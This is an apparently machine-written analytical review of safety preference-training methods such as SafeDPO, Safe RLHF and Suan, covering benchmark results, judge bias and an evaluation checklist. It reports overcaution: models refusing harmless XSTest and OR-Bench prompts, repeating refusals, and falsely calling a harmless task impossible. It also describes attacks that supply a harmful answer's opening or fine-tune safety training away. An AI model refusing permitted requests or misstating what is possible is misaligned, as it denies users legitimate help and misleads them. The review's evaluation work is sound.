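Some papers report an "attack success rate" for plain harmful requests, without adversarial prompts, in which case it equals 100% minus the harmless ratio. Cherednichenko and Klypa use it this way in their tests of Suan, and their results show that a low rate can be poor evidence of safety. Eight base models, which had no instruction training, gave harmful answers to an average of 29% of HarmBench requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, the average rose to 40%. The base models were probably no more careful, but worse at following any instructions, as their ordinary answers scored an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 after fine-tuning.

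Researchers usually measure over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so a 12% refusal rate on them doesn't mean the model refuses 12% of everyday requests. A yes-or-no refusal label can also miss vague answers, which is why Kim and Lee scored evasiveness separately in the adversarial DPO study.

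Sampling one response per prompt hides rare failures. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 responses to each prompt from Falcon 11B, an open model. Before safety training, with non-toxic prompts and a system prompt that encouraged toxicity, the average toxicity was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average for the most toxic response to each prompt was 0.88. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 3% of the time, 25 attempts have a 53% chance of producing at least one.

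### SafeDPO's main results

Kim and colleagues used SafeDPO with a margin of 10 to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared the method with the main alternatives on 798 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. A public cost model and GPT-4 each classified the responses as safe or unsafe. A public reward model scored helpfulness on the same scale as in the margin tests. GPT-5.1 classified the XSTest responses, counting partial refusals as refusals.

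| Training | Harmless, cost model (%) | Harmless, GPT-4 (%) | Helpfulness, reward model | XSTest: harmless on unsafe prompts (%) | XSTest: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45.5 | 53.0 | 0 | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6 | 43.4 | 10 | 14.5 | 0 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7 | 83.8 | 0.5 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0 | 96.6 | 4.2 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
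| SACPO | 89.6 | 96.1 | 2.8 | 86.0 | 2.4 |
| P-SACPO | 85.5 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9 | 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 12.4 |

SafeDPO's lead in safety on these prompts is well supported. On 72 of them, the cost model rated SafeDPO's response safe and Safe RLHF's unsafe, and the reverse happened on only 9. Over three seeds, SafeDPO also had a much lower average cost than Safe RLHF, −6.2 against −2.7, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.6. Training SafeDPO's policy took 23 minutes, whereas Safe RLHF needed almost ten hours, including training its two scoring models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baselines, because memory limits forced Kim and colleagues to train Safe RLHF with a smaller batch size than the published one, and they used released SACPO models instead of training their own.

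A model that scores 100% on a safety test may still give harmful answers. When none appear among $n$ prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is roughly $3/n$, which is 0.4% for the GPT-4 test and 1.5% for XSTest. The score also depends on the judge, since the cost model marked 25 of SafeDPO's responses as unsafe and GPT-4 marked none of them.

SafeDPO was more prone to over-refusal than Safe RLHF, refusing 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts compared with 8. That gap is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the hard constraint, which rules out unsafe responses completely and may make the model cautious about anything that resembles a dangerous request. Since the optimal policy doesn't favour refusals over safe answers, the caution more likely comes from how the trained network generalises. The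 obvious thing to try would be adding more harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones to the training data, with good answers marked as preferred.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of prompts that users send. Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gives 15.5 fewer harmful answers per 100 dangerous prompts, but 9.2 more refusals per 100 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. If a service receives equal numbers of both kinds, SafeDPO adds about 0.6 refusals for each harmful answer it avoids. If the harmless kind is twenty times as common, it adds about 12. Averaging parameters as in P-SACPO might reduce refusals, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this on SafeDPO, so it is unknown whether SafeDPO would still be safer than Safe RLHF at the same rate of over-refusal.

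### What counts as helpful

Kim and colleagues also had five people rate the safety and helpfulness of two responses from each of three models to 100 of the test questions. The table shows these ratings beside the automatic scores.

| Evaluator | Supervised fine-tuning only | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, human raters | 0.430 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| Helpfulness, human raters | 0.868 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
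| Helpfulness, reward model | 0 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.68 | 8.14 |

The human raters found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally safe. The difference of 0.011 between them is well within chance for 200 responses per model. The raters also marked a few per cent of SafeDPO's responses as unsafe, although GPT-4 had found none.

The human raters ranked the model without safety training far ahead on helpfulness, while both automatic evaluators ranked it last. The rankings differ because of the instructions given to the raters. For example, if a question asked how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, Kim and colleagues told the raters to mark a response with practical tips as helpful but harmful, and a response that suggests calming activities as harmless but not helpful. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the second kind of response often counts as both safe and helpful.

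Under the raters' rule, a model that correctly declines harmful requests must score lower on helpfulness. The drop from 0.868 to 0.499 therefore mostly measures the intended change in behaviour, and doesn't measure how much SafeDPO harmed the model's ordinary answers. The GPT-4 score of 8.14 has the opposite problem, because much of it may be a second measure of safety.

In one example, a user asks how to insult a "frenemy" without them noticing. The SafeDPO response advises against insults and suggests talking about boundaries. GPT-4 gave it 8 out of 10 for helpfulness under each of three scoring prompts, even though it doesn't answer the question. The response from the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels does answer the question, but it scored 4, 7 and 2 under the same prompts, so its score depended heavily on the wording of the scoring prompt.

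Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by comparing only pairs in which both responses were safe. GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO more helpful than Safe RLHF in 60% of these pairs, and more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness labels in 62%. Excluding unsafe responses removes the direct penalty for harm, but a judge can still reward a cautious tone. The DPO result is hard to reconcile with the reward model's scores, which were more than twice as high for DPO as for SafeDPO. Comparing answers to plainly harmless prompts would be a cleaner test, because there is no good reason to refuse them.

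### Judges that resemble the reward model

Safe RLHF trains a policy to score well on its reward and cost models, so high scores from closely related evaluators may show only that the training worked. Kim and colleagues tested for this by scoring the same policies with an older pair of public evaluators. The reward model in that pair has nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as Safe RLHF's.

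| Score | Older evaluators: Safe RLHF | Older evaluators: SafeDPO | Main evaluators: Safe RLHF | Main evaluators: SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 10 | 1.35 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Average harmlessness | 11.82 | 7.65 | 3.63 | 5.97 |
| Harmless ratio (%) | 91.25 | 96.00 | 88.97 | 96.87 |

The two helpfulness scales have different anchors, so the rankings are easier to compare than the scores. The older evaluators rated Safe RLHF well above DPO trained on helpfulness labels, which they gave 4.85, but the main evaluators rated it well below. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that optimising a proxy for a goal can make it a poor measure of that goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which stronger optimisation first raised performance on the real goal and then lowered it.

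The harmless ratio was more consistent across evaluators than the averages were. SafeDPO had the highest ratio with both pairs of evaluators, even though the older pair gave Safe RLHF a far higher average harmlessness. Moving already safe answers further from the threshold can raise the average without changing the ratio, which rises only when unsafe answers cross the threshold. Anyone who has to rely on a cost model related to the training signal should therefore report the ratio.

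The main evaluators aren't fully independent either. They come from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels trained SafeDPO, so they probably share some of that dataset's standards for what is safe. DPO doesn't train against a scoring model, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The human ratings are the best check on this, and in them SafeDPO tied with Safe RLHF.

### Do the results hold on other models?

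Nguyen and colleagues compared Bregman safety optimisation with SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO on Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and the same main evaluators. Their method had the best combination of helpfulness and harmless ratio on both models, with a larger lead on Qwen. On Llama, it also ranked first for both safety and helpfulness with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, while SafeDPO was fairly close on safety but behind on helpfulness.

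That is some evidence for weighting mixed pairs more strongly, but it doesn't settle which method is better. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty and the weighting by sweeps on the Qwen model with the same evaluation, and they report no repeat runs. They warn that stronger safety training may cause over-refusal, but they didn't test for it. Given SafeDPO's 12.4% on XSTest, over-refusal is the first thing to measure before adopting a method that gives the same pairs more weight.

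#### Suan and eight model families

Cherednichenko and Klypa ran a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight base models, each from a different family and with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on general instructions, then trained each on PKU-SafeRLHF with four preference methods. The table shows the results from their appendix, averaged over the eight models. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that seem harmful. A judge model gave scores from 1 to 5 to the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

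| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6 | 39.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

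DPO and SafeDPO were the safest by a wide margin, but they refused many harmless prompts and wrote worse answers. Suan gave more than twice as many harmful answers as either, but it refused harmless prompts about as often as before preference training and lost no quality. A developer with a strict limit on harm might therefore reject Suan.

The DPO row differs from Kim and colleagues' result, in which the DPO model became less safe, because the preference pairs were built from different labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa used safety labels, preferring a safe response to an unsafe one, while Kim and colleagues' least safe version used helpfulness labels. With pairs that already favoured safe responses, SafeDPO was no safer than DPO on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. On two other sets of harmful requests, it reduced the average success rate from 9.7% to 3.2% and from 5.6% to 1.7%.

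Some of SafeDPO's low success rates for harmful requests may come from broken models. On Gemma 2, only 3.3% of HarmBench requests succeeded, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 4.37 to 2.13, below the base model's 2.81. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. A broken model can also score well on diversity. On a test that asks for several different answers to one prompt, this model got 9.86 out of 10 for variety but 1.12 out of 5 for usefulness, which is more consistent with rambling than with creativity.

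The DPO and SafeDPO models fail in different ways on an OR-Bench prompt that asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO model refuses, then repeats its refusal word for word. The SafeDPO model falsely claims that creating such a virus as a practical educational tool isn't possible. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" would not count that answer as a refusal.

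The high learning rate in these runs, 200 times the one that Kim and colleagues used, probably explains part of the damage. Small adapters usually need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a rate chosen for SafeDPO might have preserved much more quality. Suan's settings came from a search that included AlpacaEval and XSTest, while the other methods in this comparison used defaults.

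The over-refusal result is more convincing because two groups found it independently. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, all eight models trained with SafeDPO refused between 15.6% and 20.1% of the XSTest prompts, not far from the 12.4% that Kim and colleagues measured. But Cherednichenko and Klypa used only 100 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, so differences of a few points on a single model mean little.

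#### The same loss with opposite results

Alami and colleagues applied a range of preference losses to Falcon 11B, using 47,077 safety-ranked pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their "Safe-DPO" is ordinary DPO on those pairs, with no margin, and is a different method from SafeDPO. Safe-DPO cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 45.6% to 1.0%, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. IPO, one of the two best methods, cut it to 0.07%, but IPO was by far the least safe method in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study.

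The models, prompts and judges differ, but a gap that large suggests that settings and data can matter more than the choice of loss. Ranking losses at one setting each is therefore a poor way to predict which will work best on another model.

Alami and colleagues conclude that preference training can be enough to make a model safe and robust. They ran no over-refusal test, so some of the 99.9% safety score may come from the model refusing far too much. They also report a loss in mathematics, but Falcon scored only 1.2% on that test before safety training, so its score could not fall far. The drop with IPO from 0.387 to 0.274 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, is clearer evidence of lost helpfulness.

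### Whether harmful behaviour is removed or only suppressed

All these measures describe what the model writes under test conditions. They do not measure whether it retains the ability to write harmful text, which matters to anyone who releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model.

Each feed-forward layer in a transformer adds together many learned vectors, each weighted by the activation of one neuron. Some of these vectors make toxic words more likely. In 2024, Lee and colleagues argued that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of the neurons for those vectors, through small changes in earlier layers. On that account, the toxic vectors stay in the network and the model learns to bypass them.

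*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the claim by selecting up to 256 neurons whose vectors were most similar to a toxicity detector and setting their activations in the original model to their values after DPO. If those neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have dropped almost as much as it did under DPO. The intervention reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop, depending on the model, so most of the effect must come from changes elsewhere in the network.

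This revises the account of where the change happens, but it doesn't show that DPO erases anything. A change spread over many neurons might be harder to undo by editing a few of them, but further training could still reverse it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites evidence that removing the safety training of open-weight models is relatively easy, at least compared with increasing their underlying biological capabilities.

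*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers more hope for removal. It found that pruning selected parameters can remove a model's ability to produce harmful content while preserving its ability to recognise and explain it. Alignment training made the parameters behind harmful responses easier to separate from those behind harmless abilities, even though refusal itself remained brittle. The work isn't specific to DPO, but it suggests that lasting removal may need a step after preference training that targets the parameters behind harmful responses.

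The size of the penalty is another reason to expect suppression. At SafeDPO's default settings, a long unsafe response can reach the target gap while its typical token keeps more than half of its original probability. If the reduction falls mostly on the first few tokens, the probabilities of the later tokens hardly change. Someone who supplies the opening of a harmful answer may then get the rest, a weakness that dual-objective optimisation tries to fix.

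A simple test is to fine-tune the penalised model and its reference model on the same small set of examples and track how quickly harmful answers return. If the penalised model soon behaves like the reference model, the penalty has mostly suppressed the harmful behaviour rather than removed it. A slow return would be a good sign but not proof of removal, because a different training set might bring the behaviour back faster.

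### How far the evidence reaches

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 13 billion parameters, and the two in the Bregman study have 0.5 and 3 billion. Kim and colleagues found similar harmless ratios in models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, but they measured over-refusal only in their main comparison. Larger models may distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them more reliably, so SafeDPO's over-refusal could well shrink with scale, but nobody has published a test of this.

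The more serious limit is that all four comparisons train on PKU-SafeRLHF, so they share its categories of harm, label errors and style of safe response. Yes-or-no labels on single responses also miss some harms. For example, several answers that are each safe can together reveal dangerous information, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out.

The one apparent exception is Cherednichenko and Klypa, who also report AlpacaEval scores for models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. These scores shouldn't count as evidence from a second dataset until a pattern in them is explained. To two decimal places, all 32 equal the corresponding PKU-SafeRLHF score times a constant that is the same for all eight models and varies only by method: 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs would not produce such a pattern. The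 study's other results deserve an independent rerun, which its public code and data should make possible.

### An evaluation checklist

1. Test the reference model, plain DPO on the same corrected pairs, and the penalised model together, with identical prompts and sampling settings.
2. Report the harmless ratio next to over-refusal, with the number of prompts for each. Use all 250 harmless XSTest prompts and add a sample of real user requests.
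3. Sample at least ten responses to each dangerous prompt and report the share of prompts with one or more harmful answers.
4. Use two safety judges, at least one of them unrelated to the training labels and scoring models. Have people check the responses on which the judges disagree.
5. Measure helpfulness on harmless prompts only, and include mathematics or another task with checkable answers that the reference model can already do.
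6. Read 50 responses to dangerous prompts that the judges marked as safe, and sort them into refusals, useful safe answers, evasions and nonsense.
7. Try reworded requests and supplied openings, and run a short fine-tuning test if anyone outside the team will be able to train the model.
8. Repeat the whole evaluation on a second training seed before claiming a difference of a few points.
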